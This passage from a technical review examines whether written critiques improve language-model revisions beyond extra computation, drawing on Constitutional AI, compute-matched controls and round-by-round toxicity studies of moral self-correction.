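| AIME 2025 | 30 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| AMC | 40 | 26 | 27 | 11 | 13 |
| MATH500 | 500 | 402 | 408 | 278 | 290 |
| Total | 600 | 435 | 443 | 290 | 307 |

On a fifth benchmark, OlympiadBench, critiques raised the 7B model from 44.9% to 47.2% and the 1.5B model from 23.0% to 24.5%.

Bilal and colleagues conclude that critiques are especially useful for weaker models. The smaller model did gain more on the four benchmarks in the table, but its gains were only two AMC problems against the larger model's one, and twelve MATH500 problems against six. On OlympiadBench the larger model gained more. The models also differ in more than size, since the 7B model is specialized for mathematics and the 1.5B model is general-purpose.

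Even the gain of 12 problems on MATH500 is uncertain. It would pass a standard 5% significance test only if at most 36 of the 500 problems were solved by one version of the pipeline but not the other. Both versions sample solutions at random, so even two runs of the same version would differ on some problems. The paper reports no repeated runs.

The direction of the results is more convincing than their size. Critiques did better in nine of the ten comparisons and tied in the tenth. If they made no difference, all nine results would go in the same direction about once in 256 tries. The critique step therefore probably helps a little, but some of the benefit may come from the extra calls, since removing the step cuts the number of calls per problem from 104 to 72.

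Most of the pipeline's improvement did not need critiques. On MATH500, the 1.5B model scored 29.4% with a simple vote over eight solutions, 55.6% with refinement but no critique, and 58.0% with the full pipeline. Refinement without a critique accounts for 26.2 of the 28.6 points gained.

### Two problems against the usual variation

A second experiment on the AMC problems shows roughly how much scores vary for reasons other than the critique. Bilal and colleagues kept the critique in place throughout and varied the number of solutions and the number of rounds. The table gives the number of problems solved out of 40.

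| Model | Solutions | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 4 rounds | 5 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3 | 21.05% | 11 | 20.5% | 20.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8 | 10 | 11 | 13 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 11 |
| Ministral-8B | 3 | 10 | 13 | 9 | 15 |
| Ministral-8B | 5 | 15 | 17 | 17 | 15 |
| Ministral-8B | 8 | 18 | 14 | 17 | 16 |
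| Ministral-8B | 10 | 17 | 16 | 17 | 15 |

Three cells show the paper's percentages unchanged because 20.5% and 21.05% don't correspond to whole numbers of problems out of 40. They would fit 8 out of 39 and 8 out of 38, so one or two problems may be missing from those runs.

The ablation used eight solutions and four rounds. At that setting, the 1.5B model solved 13 AMC problems with critiques and 11 without. With critiques and a fifth round, it also solved 11. Ministral-8B, with three solutions, solved 13 problems with three rounds, 9 with four and 15 with five. These swings of four and six problems are unlikely to reflect a real effect of the number of rounds, so the 1.5B model's two-problem gain is very weak evidence that critiques help.

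A worked example in the paper's appendix also raises doubts about what the critiques contribute. The task is to find an angle, and the correct answer is 28°. In the second round of one solution, the critique objects to the reasoning and proposes an equation that would make the angle negative. The model doesn't use the equation, but it rewrites its argument and again gets 28°, its answer before the critique. Bilal and colleagues present this as a success. The objection did prompt a new argument, but that argument equates the wrong pair of angles in an isosceles triangle. Scoring only the final answer would miss both this error and the critique's faulty equation.

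### Better critiques that hardly improve the writing

Writing tasks can have many different good answers, unlike planning and mathematics problems, whose answers a program can check. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) studied writing tasks in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, using 1,000 prompts from WritingBench, whose evaluator is a model. They compared critiques from a smaller and a larger critic using the same refiner, and compared a smaller and a larger refiner using the same critique. A separate model, gpt-oss-120B, judged the quality of each critique and how closely the refiner followed it.

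The table shows the change on a 10-point scale when the larger model replaces the smaller one.

| Change | Comparisons | Quality of critique | How closely the refiner followed it | Quality of revision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Larger critic | 5 | +0.10 to +0.33 | −0.22 to +0.04 | +0.02 to +0.15 |
| Larger refiner | 4 | same critique | +1.00 to +1.76 | +0.31 to +0.56 |

Revisions improved by an average of about 0.09 points with a larger critic and 0.39 with a larger refiner. This agrees with Yang and colleagues' results on very different tasks.

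An example suggests one reason. The task was to revise a martial-arts story so that calligraphy shaped its characters and themes. The 8B critic proposed local changes, such as adding a former rival and giving the mentor a bigger part, and the 8B refiner made most of them. The 32B critic proposed a redesign that connected the symbolism, the villain's motives, the climax, the ending and the dialogue. The judge rated this critique higher, at 9.00 against 8.33, but the refiner adopted only scattered pieces of it. The refiner's score for following the critique was 3.50, compared with 8.75 for the 8B critique. Kim and colleagues chose this case to illustrate the problem, and they warn against concluding that small critics are better in general.

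They also ran the ablation with Qwen3-8B as the refiner, whose first answers averaged 72.33 points. Direct revision raised the average by 0.97 points, a fixed, generic critique by 1.01, and a critique from the untrained gpt-oss-120B by 1.49. The untrained critic therefore added only about half a point over direct revision, even though it was fifteen times the size of the refiner.

An 8B critic trained by Kim and colleagues did much better, with revisions gaining 2.78 points. Its training rewarded critiques that identified a real weakness, that the refiner followed, and that led to an improvement in that same respect. When each answer instead received a critique meant for a different answer, the gain fell to 0.55 points, below that of direct revision. This refiner gained more from critiques it could act on than from those of a much larger model.

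### How far do these results apply to harmlessness?

None of these comparisons measured harmlessness, and there are good reasons to expect critiques to help less with it. A critique helps a planner by identifying which of many constraints the plan breaks, information that the instruction to correct the errors doesn't include. In a typical red-team example, most of the answer is harmful, and the revision instruction already specifies the kind of harm to remove.

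Harmful answers are also easier to repair. Replacing almost any of them with a refusal removes the harm, whereas refusing to plan a set of meetings scores zero. The replacement may discard correct parts of the answer, but a harmlessness score doesn't measure that loss. Much of what a critique contributes to planning or coding is therefore unnecessary when a refusal is enough. This could explain why critiques add ten points on Meeting Planning but don't noticeably improve a large model's harmlessness.

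The findings about refiners probably carry over better. In Chacón Menke and Tan's experiments, Llama-3.1 often identified the harm in its critique but kept the harmful content in its revision, much as the small refiners failed to apply sound critiques. A better critic would do little to improve such a model's revisions.

Harmlessness looks more like the other tasks when a refusal is a poor answer. For example, a reply to a reasonable medical question may be long and useful but contain one dangerous dose. The refiner has to find and correct the dose without losing the rest, and a critique that points to it could make a real difference. But the model has to detect the error first. ChatGPT approved 94% of its own mathematics solutions, and critiques by Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 missed even blatant harm. A model that gets a dose wrong in its answer may well approve the same dose in its critique.

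## Does the gain come from what the critique says or from the extra computation?

Both the content of the critique and the extra computation seem to matter. Refiners usually do better with a critique of the answer being revised than with a critique of some other answer, so the content has an effect. But when researchers use the same computation for extra attempts instead of critiques, the results tend to be as good or better.

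### How extra computation can look like a good critique

A critiqued revision takes an extra call, so a plain comparison attributes to the critique any gain that call would have produced if used another way. Mirzaei (2026) illustrates the problem in *Sample More, Reflect Less* with the *SELF-REFINE* loop. Three rounds of critique and revision take seven calls, and seven independent attempts would probably have raised accuracy too, so a better final answer doesn't show that the critique helped.

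Selecting the best of several revisions can produce a large gain even without a critique. If a refiner writes nine direct revisions of the same answer and a perfect judge picks the best of the first eight, that revision would beat the ninth eight times out of nine.

*Feedback as an Interface* (2026) notes that refinement studies tend to vary the critic, the content of the critique, the instructions and the wording at once. Scores can rise for reasons unrelated to the feedback. *SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (2024) re-examined a *SELF-REFINE* task that involves writing sentences that include given keywords, and found that scores kept rising as the sentences grew longer, even where the revisions ignored the feedback and added no new keywords.

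Three controls can help to separate these effects:

| Control | What it holds equal | Weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Several direct revisions, with the best one selected | Calls or tokens | Depends on how good the selection is |
| A critique written for a different answer | Length and style of the critique | Can mislead the refiner |
| A fixed, generic critique | The presence of a critique | Usually much shorter than a real one |

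*Form, Not Content?* (2026), a study of code repair, uses "placebo" for controls that keep the form of the feedback but remove its error content or pair it with the wrong task.

A critique could beat the first control, "best of several", simply because the model is bad at choosing among its outputs. Mirzaei had small models write eight solutions to each mathematics problem and then pick the best. Taking the most common answer among the same eight solutions was better by 5 to 17 percentage points for 1.5B and 3B models, but by only 1 to 2 points for a 7B model. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) found that small code models judging their own outputs did no better than random selection.

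### An early test on summaries

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022) compared revisions made with a critique to direct revisions, made without one, some months before *Constitutional AI* appeared. The task was to summarize one aspect of a passage. In one example, the summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, the critique was that the answer should mention that the setting is a video game, and the revision added that the kingdom is in Minecraft.

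The researchers fine-tuned five models of different capability on human demonstrations of every step, including both kinds of revision. Each model also learned to answer two yes-or-no questions, and the probability of "yes", as a share of the total for "yes" and "no", served as a score:

- The helpfulness score estimates whether a critique is valid and helpful.
- The critiqueability score estimates whether an answer contains a flaw, so a lower score is better.

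For critiqued revisions, the model wrote several critiques, kept the one with the highest helpfulness score and revised the answer once. For direct revisions, it could write several revisions and keep the one with the best critiqueability score. In both cases, the model kept the original answer if its critiqueability score was better than the revision's.

Critiqued revisions appeared to beat direct revisions only when the critique was the best of several. Both kinds of revision clearly improved on the original answers of the larger models but did little or nothing for the small ones. When the researchers removed the option of keeping the original answer, small models were exceptionally bad at critiqued revision.

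Critiques did less well when the methods used similar compute. Selecting among critiques was about as good as writing eight fresh answers and keeping the best, but selecting the best of eight direct revisions appeared better than either. Saunders and colleagues describe these results as somewhat noisy. In their list of contributions, they mention that selected critiques beat direct revision but leave out the comparison with the best of eight direct revisions.

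The way the scores were used probably helped the direct revisions. The critiqueability score was computed on eight finished texts, so a revision that had gone wrong could be rejected. The helpfulness score was computed on the critiques before any revision existed, so if the refiner applied the best critique badly, the only alternative was the original answer.

But the critiqueability score is also a crude way to choose between revisions, because it estimates whether a text has any flaw, not how serious its flaws are. Labelers found something to criticize in well over half of the outputs from even the best models, and the score may not favor the least flawed summary among flawed ones. The direct revisions might have been even stronger if they had been selected with a score trained to compare whole summaries.

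The compute was only roughly equal. Eight critiques and one revision take nine calls, while the direct revisions take eight. A critique can be a single sentence, so the direct revisions probably involved generating more text, although every call also had to process the passage. A cleaner test would compare one of four critiqued revisions with one of eight direct revisions, each chosen by the same score.

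The training data may also have narrowed the gap. People wrote the demonstration revisions at the same time as the critiques, so a model trained on their direct revisions may have learned from people who had just described the flaw.

Bai and colleagues sampled one critique per round and used it without selection. Saunders and colleagues saw no clear advantage over direct revision in that condition, so the two results agree, at least for large models. Selecting among critiques might have helped the 52B model in particular, since many of its critiques were inaccurate.

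### Matching the number of tokens

Mirzaei counted every token that a method generated, including the critiques, and compared the method with a majority vote over as many fresh answers as the same number of tokens allowed. The comparison used Qwen2.5 models and 150 questions from each of two benchmarks, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH-500 (competition problems). The table gives accuracy in percent.

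| Model and benchmark | One answer | Three rounds of *SELF-REFINE* | Vote at the same token cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 72.0 | 72.0 | 78.3 |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 47.3 | 47.3 | 53.6 |
| 3B, GSM8K | 83.3 | 83.3 | 88.1 |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 61.3 | 58.7 | 63.7 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 88.7 | 88.7 | 92.3 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 73.0 |

*SELF-REFINE* did worse than the vote in all six settings, by 3.6 to 6.3 points, and three of the differences remained significant after correcting for testing several methods. Three rounds of critique and revision used about five to six times as many tokens as a single answer, but accuracy was identical in five settings and lower in the sixth. Either the loop changed very few answers or it made as many correct answers wrong as it fixed.

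The experiment compares the loop with a set of fresh answers rather than with direct revisions. It therefore shows that the whole loop was a poor use of tokens, but not whether the loop would have done any better without its critiques. In the pipeline that Bilal and colleagues tested, refinement did beat a vote by a wide margin but used at least nine times as many calls.

In *Falsification, Not Exposure*, small code models given the same number of outputs solved as many problems by trying again without feedback as with feedback that included the results of running their code. But the two methods solved different problems, so a pipeline that used both might have solved more than either alone.

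A majority vote needs answers that can match exactly, as numbers do. For harmlessness, the natural substitute is to write two direct revisions and keep the one with the higher preference model score. If the scores of direct revisions to the same answer had a standard deviation of 0.5, for example, keeping the better of two would raise the average by about 0.28. Bai and colleagues found the advantage of critiques barely noticeable in their largest models, and it could easily be smaller than that. A second model, or people, would have to do the final scoring, because the first model's errors would inflate the scores of the revisions it selected.

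### Relevant, irrelevant and generic critiques

*Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement* (Kapusuzoglu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) varies the content of the critique and holds everything else fixed. In this method, a small student model answers a question, and a larger teacher writes a critique and a corrected answer. The student then learns to produce the corrected answer from the question, its own answer and the critique. At test time it receives only the question.

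The ablation used three training sets with the same 10,000 or so problems, student answers and corrected answers. The sets differed only in the critique, which was the original one, a real critique from an unrelated problem, or a fixed sentence that called the answer incorrect and asked for a corrected solution. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs.

| Critique during training | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | GSM8K |
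| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relevant | 55.5 | 31.7 | 12.2 | 85.5 |
| Irrelevant | 53.3 | 18.3 | 6.7 | 85.6 |
| Generic | 54.0 | 26.7 | 7.8 | 85.7 |

Relevant critiques did best on the three harder benchmarks. On GSM8K, all three versions scored about the same, close to the student's 85.3% before this training. An easy benchmark can therefore hide a difference that shows up on harder ones, as may have happened in *Constitutional AI*.

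AMC and AIME are small sets, so these percentages come from low counts. Over three runs, the student solved 38 of 120 AMC problems after training with relevant critiques, 32 with generic ones and 22 with irrelevant ones. On AIME, it solved 11, 7 and 6 out of 90. This is fairly good evidence that relevant critiques beat irrelevant ones. But Kapusuzoglu and colleagues also conclude that irrelevant critiques are worse than generic ones on AIME, where the difference is one solved problem.

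On AMC, relevant critiques beat irrelevant ones by 13.3 points but beat the generic sentence by only 5. Most of the larger gap seems to come from harm done by the irrelevant critiques, so they are not a neutral placebo. An experimenter who used only the irrelevant control would overestimate how much a good critique adds, and it is better to run both controls.

In this experiment, Kapusuzoglu and colleagues tested whether a student learns more from corrected answers when it also trains on the critiques. Bai and colleagues tested something different in *Constitutional AI*, which was whether a critique changes the revision. SL-CAI's training data never included critiques, so the result from Kapusuzoglu and colleagues might be a reason to try adding them. It can't show that critiques lead to better revisions, because the corrected answers were the same with and without the critiques.

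Prompting experiments with similar controls suggest the same conclusion. One is Kim and colleagues' test of mismatched critiques on writing tasks. Another, in *LLMs are Superior Feedback Providers* (2024), had GPT-3 make first judgments in a lie-detection task and GPT-4 give feedback on them. Replacing the feedback with the words "No feedback." removed most of the improvement, although prompting the model again still helped slightly. Shuffling the feedback between examples also caused a significant drop.

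In both experiments, the successful critiques came from a model that had special training the refiner lacked or was more capable overall. When one model without special training fills both roles, as in *Constitutional AI*, the critique contains less that the refiner couldn't work out without it.

### Deciding whether to revise, and how

A critique can determine whether an answer needs revising, and it can guide the revision. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, studied a pipeline in which the critic first accepts or rejects the answer. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote one solution to each of 100 olympiad mathematics problems, and three critics reviewed the same solutions. After a rejection, Gemini received the critique and revised its answer once.

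| Critic | Final accuracy | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers repaired | Correct answers spoiled | Tokens per problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 52% | – | – | – | – | 668 |
| Gemini itself | 58% | 41 of 48 | 18 of 52 | 9 | 3 | 2,207 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 64% | 27 of 48 | 1 of 52 | 12 | 0 | 3,511 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52% | 2 of 48 | 0 of 52 | 0 | 0 | 1,353 |

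Gemini caught the most errors in its own work, but it also rejected 18 correct answers. These false rejections did little damage only because Gemini returned the same answer anyway in 15 of those cases. In the other three, it changed the correct answer to a wrong one.

The critics differed less clearly in how well they guided the revision. When Gemini changed a wrong answer, it reached the right one in 9 of 32 cases after its own critique and in 12 of 24 after a critique from gpt-oss-20b. With so few cases, chance could explain the gap. Tanveer presents the study as a pilot and concludes that the critic's ability mainly affects which answers it rejects.

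The verdict and the critique always came together, so the study doesn't show whether the text of the critique mattered. Keeping the same rejections but replacing each critique with a fixed request to try again would test this. The study also didn't control for the extra computation. The tokens used with gpt-oss-20b would have been enough for about five answers per problem, and a vote over those might have matched its 64%.

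The decision can also fail in the opposite direction. Mirzaei tested Reflexion, in which the model tries again only if it judges its answer wrong. The 1.5B model judged all of its answers correct, so it never revised any of them.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, gave models error-free feedback that also showed whether a draft needed revision. They asked 19 models to write text under constraints that a program could check, such as an exact word count. After each draft, the program listed every remaining violation, and the model had up to eight revisions to fix them. Average success still ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

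Starting from the same drafts by Qwen3 14B, Llama 3.1 8B met the length constraints in 84.6% of cases and Qwen3 14B in 15.8%, so different first drafts don't explain the difference between the models. Another Qwen3 model, with 30 billion parameters in total, typically left the word count unchanged when told to remove up to 10 words or add up to 20. Keeping to a word count is an unusual skill, and these gaps may not carry over to removing harm. But they show that even a perfect critique can fail to improve an answer, so a weak result from a critique ablation doesn't prove that the critiques had no useful content.

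The pipeline in *Constitutional AI* revises every answer, with or without a critique, so the ablation tests only how the critique guides the revision. Saunders and colleagues also tested mainly this guidance, because both kinds of revision used the same score to decide whether to keep the original. Deciding whether to revise would have added little in the first round on red-team prompts, where most first answers need work. It would matter more on ordinary prompts, where the first answer is often fine and an unnecessary revision could make it less useful.

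### Direct revision by a model that reasons

The 52B model in *Constitutional AI* had no separate reasoning stage, so in a direct revision it began writing the new answer immediately. A reasoning model can criticize the old answer in its reasoning first, and that reasoning may be longer than a written critique would have been. In that case, a fair comparison has to count tokens, including reasoning tokens, because the number of calls doesn't measure computation.

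*ToolRM* (2025) shows how easily the effect of a critique's content can be confused with the effect of extra computation. A 4B model without reasoning wrote calls to software tools and then corrected them with the help of a critic. A trained critic that reasons raised accuracy by 11.4 points compared with no critic. The untrained version of that critic, which also reasons and is the same size as the refiner, raised it by 9.4. Some of the gain may come from the critiques and some from having a reasoning model examine the problem. Length alone doesn't explain the results, because the trained critic did better with an average of 1,111 tokens than the untrained one did with 3,211.

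Separating these effects requires testing both direct and critiqued revision with the refiner's reasoning on and off. If critiques helped only with reasoning off, the reasoning would probably be providing the same benefit as the critique. If they still helped with reasoning on, explicitly asking the model to look for faults would seem to add something it doesn't do unprompted. In the *ToolRM* comparison, only the critic reasons, and Asad and colleagues switched reasoning off where they could, so neither study shows how much a written critique helps a refiner that already reasons.

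## How much harmlessness does each further round add?

The first round removes most of the harm, and each further round adds less. Bai and colleagues found that harmlessness scores kept rising over four rounds, but improvements after the first were hard to see when they read the revisions. In a later experiment on toxic text, the first round with a detailed instruction produced 83% to 94% of the total reduction in toxicity over four rounds, depending on the model.

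### Rising scores, barely visible improvements

Bai and colleagues scored the first answer (round 0) and each of the four revisions on a set of red-team prompts. They used three 52B preference models trained only on human comparisons, one for harmlessness, one for helpfulness and one for a mixture of both. The harmlessness and mixed scores rose at every round, while the helpfulness score fell. The paper plots these results in a figure, but its text gives no numerical gains by round or model size.

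The fall in helpfulness is largely intended. Shoplifting tips are useful to someone who asks for them, so a model trained only on helpfulness comparisons will tend to give an answer a lower score for leaving them out. The mixed score is more informative, and its rise predicts that people would prefer the later revisions overall. Bai and colleagues concluded that further revisions bring some benefit, though the later ones score in the high range, where the preference model is less reliable.

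In the samples they read, the later rounds looked less useful. The first revision removed most of the harm. Later ones sometimes improved the answer further, but this was less obvious, and the appendix describes the improvements as minor.

Both findings can be true. Suppose the first round raised the score by 2 and each later round by 0.3. The predicted preference for the newer answer would be 88% after the first round and about 57% after each later one. Reliably distinguishing 57% from 50% would take about 350 human comparisons, so someone reading a few dozen samples could easily miss a real gain.

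As with critiques, a small number of prompts could raise the average harmlessness score. If the first revision fails on one prompt in twenty, a second round gives the model another chance at that prompt and does little for the other nineteen. In that case, a developer could avoid most of the extra computation by running later rounds only on answers that still score badly.

Other papers that use several rounds often omit the intermediate results. *Statutory AI* first ran four rounds of the Constitutional AI method, without worked examples. Vulnerability to harmful requests fell by at least 42 percentage points according to both language models used as judges. These figures compare the first answers with the outcome after all four rounds, so nearly all of the fall could have come in the first round.

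### Models trained on one to four rounds

For a developer who uses the revisions as training data, the trained model matters more than the revisions themselves. Bai and colleagues trained a series of models to study how the number of rounds affects the trained model. They trained SL-CAI-1 on the first revisions only, SL-CAI-2 on the first and second, and so on up to SL-CAI-4, which used all four. But the main text of the paper doesn't compare these models' results.

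Such a comparison would have been hard to interpret anyway, because each further round also adds training data. SL-CAI-4 was trained on four times as many revisions as SL-CAI-1. If both were also trained on the same 270,592 ordinary helpful answers, revisions made up 40% of the data for SL-CAI-1 and 73% for SL-CAI-4. That difference alone might have made SL-CAI-4 more harmless and less helpful.

Including the earlier revisions also dilutes any benefit from the later ones. Let g₂, g₃ and g₄ be the average gains in score from rounds two, three and four. The fourth revisions score g₂ + g₃ + g₄ higher than the first, but the average over all four revisions is only (3g₂ + 2g₃ + g₄)/4 higher. If each gain were 0.3, the fourth revisions would score 0.9 higher, while the pooled data would average only 0.45 higher.

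A cleaner experiment would train each model on the revisions from a single round. Every training set would then have the same number of revisions and the same number of helpful answers, and only the number of rounds used to produce each revision would differ.

### Toxicity after each round

In *Explaining Intrinsic Moral Self-Correction with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2025) report the kind of round-by-round figures missing from *Constitutional AI*. They tested six models with 2.6 to 7 billion parameters. Each model completed 500 sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text fragments that tend to draw toxic language from models, and then revised each completion four times.

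The model revised directly, without writing a critique, and received the same instruction in every round, in either a weak or a strong version. The weak version called for a clear, respectful and non-toxic completion. The strong version also ruled out hate speech, personal attacks and profanity, which makes it closer to the instructions in *Constitutional AI*, which name the harms to remove.

The table gives the average toxicity under the strong instruction, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each value is the mean of the scores from two automatic classifiers. The last column gives the share of the total drop in toxicity that occurred in the first round.

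| Model | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Share of fall in round 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LFM2-2.6B | 0.633 | 0.364 | 0.330 | 0.320 | 0.311 | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.650 | 0.244 | 0.231 | 0.225 | 0.218 | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.573 | 0.191 | 0.167 | 0.156 | 0.154 | 91% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.268 | 0.072 | 0.059 | 0.049 | 0.046 | 88% |
| Zephyr-7B-alpha | 0.222 | 0.062 | 0.059 | 0.057 | 0.047 | 91% |
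| Zephyr-7B-beta | 0.238 | 0.105 | 0.088 | 0.079 | 0.078 | 83% |

Rounds two to four took three more calls per prompt but accounted for only 6% to 17% of the total reduction in toxicity. Their effect looks somewhat larger when measured against the toxicity left after the first round. They removed 11% of it for Qwen2.5-3B and 36% for Mistral-7B, with the other models in between.

Some of the later steps are small enough to be chance. Lee and colleagues ran the strong and weak versions of the instruction separately, but both used the same request for the first completion, so their round-0 scores should differ only through random variation. For Qwen2.5-7B the scores were 0.573 and 0.557, a gap of 0.016, which is larger than the change from round two to round four. Scores within one run probably vary less than this, because each completion is a revision of the one before. Across both versions,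 toxicity fell in 35 of the 36 later steps and rose by 0.001 in the other, so later rounds probably do help a little.

The first round of revision cut Qwen2.5-7B's toxicity by two thirds, from 0.573 to 0.191. The next three rounds repeated the same instruction but removed little of what remained, and toxicity leveled off at about 0.15. If each of those rounds had also removed two thirds of the remaining toxicity, the scores would have fallen to 0.064, 0.021 and 0.007.

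Part of this lower limit may come from the task. In the paper's example, the opening describes a violent assault, and the model keeps the opening words in its revision because it has to complete that sentence. If the classifiers score the opening along with the continuation, no number of rounds can remove all the toxicity. A model answering a red-team prompt can instead discard its whole answer and start again.

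### The instruction and the model mattered more than extra rounds

With the weak instruction, the first round accounted for 74% to 90% of the total fall. This share was lower than with the strong instruction for all six models, so later rounds accounted for a larger share.

For most models, the weak and strong instructions led to similar toxicity after four rounds. Qwen2.5-3B was the exception. Its toxicity was 0.304 after four rounds with the weak instruction, but 0.244 after a single round with the strong one, which has an extra sentence naming the faults to avoid.

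Differences between models were larger still. After four rounds with the strong instruction, LFM2-2.6B wrote more toxic completions (0.311) than Mistral-7B or either Zephyr model wrote on the first attempt (0.222 to 0.268). Model size doesn't explain much of the pattern in the table. Qwen2.5-7B ended with less toxicity than Qwen2.5-3B, but the first round accounted for about nine tenths of the drop in toxicity in both.

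The first round may dominate for reasons that have little to do with morality. Lee and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, starting from 500 harmless openings and telling the models to make their completions toxic. With the strong version of that instruction, the first round produced 90% to 93% of the total rise in toxicity in every model. A model seems to make most of the requested change the first time it receives an instruction, whatever the instruction is, and repeating the instruction gives it no new information.

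That is a reason for caution in applying these percentages to *Constitutional AI*, where each round draws a new principle, so the requested revision may differ. Lee and colleagues also kept all the earlier instructions and completions in the model's context, while Bai and colleagues kept only the latest revision. The first revisions in *Constitutional AI* may have left either more or less for a later round to correct than those of Lee and colleagues.

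### What happens over ten rounds

Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) tested longer sequences of rounds in *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*. They ran ten rounds for text detoxification and a sentence-writing task, and five for the other four tasks. They used a 7B Zephyr model for the text tasks and GPT-4 for the two tasks involving images. Performance improved and then leveled off on all six tasks, after about six rounds on average for detoxification.

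Their rounds are numbered differently from those in *Constitutional AI*. The first round adds the instruction to the original question and produces a guided first answer. Revision begins in the second round, so six rounds consist of one guided answer and five revisions.

This matters for social bias and jailbreak defense, the two tasks on which performance was already at its best after the first round, because it means the revisions added nothing on them. In both tasks, the model chooses from fixed options instead of rewriting a harmful answer, so revision can't improve a choice that is already right. In the bias task, the model picks one of three answers to a question that the context leaves open, and the unbiased choice is that the answer is unknown. In the jailbreak task, the model says yes or no to whether a response it has given describes harmful behavior.

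Liu and colleagues explain the slower convergence on detoxification by noting that free text can change gradually. Harmful answers in a red-team dataset may fall between these two cases. A request for shoplifting tips is close to a yes-or-no choice, because an answer either gives the tips or doesn't. An answer with a mildly prejudiced tone could improve gradually over several rounds.

Convergence after six rounds is consistent with the results of Lee and colleagues, who found nearly all of the effect in the first round. A curve can make 90% of its total fall in one step and still take several more to flatten, and most models in their data were still improving very slightly in the fourth round.

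The wording of the instructions may also have slowed convergence in the longer study. After the first answer, Liu and colleagues asked the model to evaluate the toxicity of its completion and provide a less toxic one. The template had no place for a written evaluation, so this was still a form of direct revision. A model can satisfy a request for something "less toxic" with a small change, and each new round repeats that request. Lee and colleagues asked for a non-toxic completion from the start. A developer who wants the benefit in one round should probably describe the desired answer instead of asking for an improvement on the last one.

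### Why the gains might shrink

Liu and colleagues propose a mechanism for the leveling off. In their account, the instruction activates a moral concept inside the model, the concept makes the model less uncertain about what to write, and the answers stop changing once the concept is stable. They express the first part with an equation:

p(yₜ | xₜ) = p(yₜ | moral, xₜ) p(moral | xₜ) + p(yₜ | immoral, xₜ) p(immoral | xₜ)

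Here xₜ is everything in the context at round t, including the earlier answers, and yₜ is the new answer. An example with invented numbers shows how this could produce convergence. Suppose the model writes a non-toxic answer 95% of the time when the moral concept is active and 30% of the time when the immoral one is. If the probability of the moral concept rises from 50% to 90% and then to 98%, the chance of a non-toxic answer rises from 62.5% to 88.5% and then to 93.7%. The second gain is much smaller, and further rounds can't raise the chance above 95%.

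But the equation is a standard rule of probability and would hold for any two concepts that cover all the possibilities, so the evidence for the mechanism has to come from measurements.

Liu and colleagues measured the concept with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations to separate toxic from non-toxic internet comments. The classifier's weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the researchers tracked how closely the activations lined up with it at each round. They measured uncertainty by how much the meaning of the model's answers varied when it answered the same prompt repeatedly. Both measures stabilized over successive rounds.

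In another test, Liu and colleagues replaced the instruction in rounds two, five and eight with one asking for more toxic text. The probe reading became more toxic at once, even though the earlier instructions had all been moral. They call the activated concept irreversible, meaning that it stays moral as long as the instructions do. The test also shows that the latest instruction mattered more than the earlier ones, so several rounds of correction gave the model no lasting resistance to a bad instruction.

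Liu and colleagues also tested whether changes in the probe reading could predict changes in uncertainty. For each of 2,000 prompts, they picked two rounds at random, and a classifier used the change in the probe reading between them to predict whether uncertainty had risen or fallen. It was right 83.18% of the time on 400 prompts held back for testing. They treat this as support for a causal link, but both quantities change steadily over the rounds, so a classifier that could only tell which round came later might do nearly as well. They also don't report the accuracy of always guessing the more common outcome.

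An earlier version of the work, *On the Intrinsic Self-Correction Capability of LLMs* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2024), includes another step in the chain, in which lower uncertainty improves the model's calibration (the match between its confidence and its accuracy) and better calibration then improves performance. The 2025 paper keeps the calibration results as supporting evidence but leaves calibration out of the main explanation. Either version fits measurements that all level off at about the same time.

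Lee and colleagues found stronger evidence that internal changes affect behavior by altering the activations directly. They first measured how a model's activations, averaged over its completion, shifted between round zero and round one. This shift was similar in direction to the difference between the model's activations on non-toxic and toxic text. They then added the shift to the activations while the model wrote a first completion, with no correction instruction in the context. In all six models, this reduced toxicity by more than the strong instruction had.

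For each model, Lee and colleagues report the best result from a search over layers and strengths, which favors the shift in that comparison. Still, the experiment shows that the shift is enough to make completions less toxic. It doesn't show whether the instruction works only through this shift, which could be tested by removing the shift while leaving the instruction in place. They studied only the shift from the first round, because so little happened afterwards, so their experiment can't explain why the later gains are small. It also doesn't test the part of the proposed mechanism that involves uncertainty.

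### Does the model remove the toxic text or add to it?

A toxicity score can fall even when the offending words remain. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality*, argue that this kind of correction is superficial. They examined how a 7B Mistral model without safety training revised its responses to 300 randomly chosen prompts from the same collection of toxic fragments. For 87% of the prompts, the model followed a similar pattern over the rounds, tending to keep its earlier text, including the toxic phrase, and add harmless sentences after it.

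In their example, the first completion reports that US Soccer suspended the goalkeeper Hope Solo for calling Sweden's team "a bunch of cowards". The second adds that many people found the statement offensive and that she apologized. The third still contains the insult and adds a sentence about the consequences.

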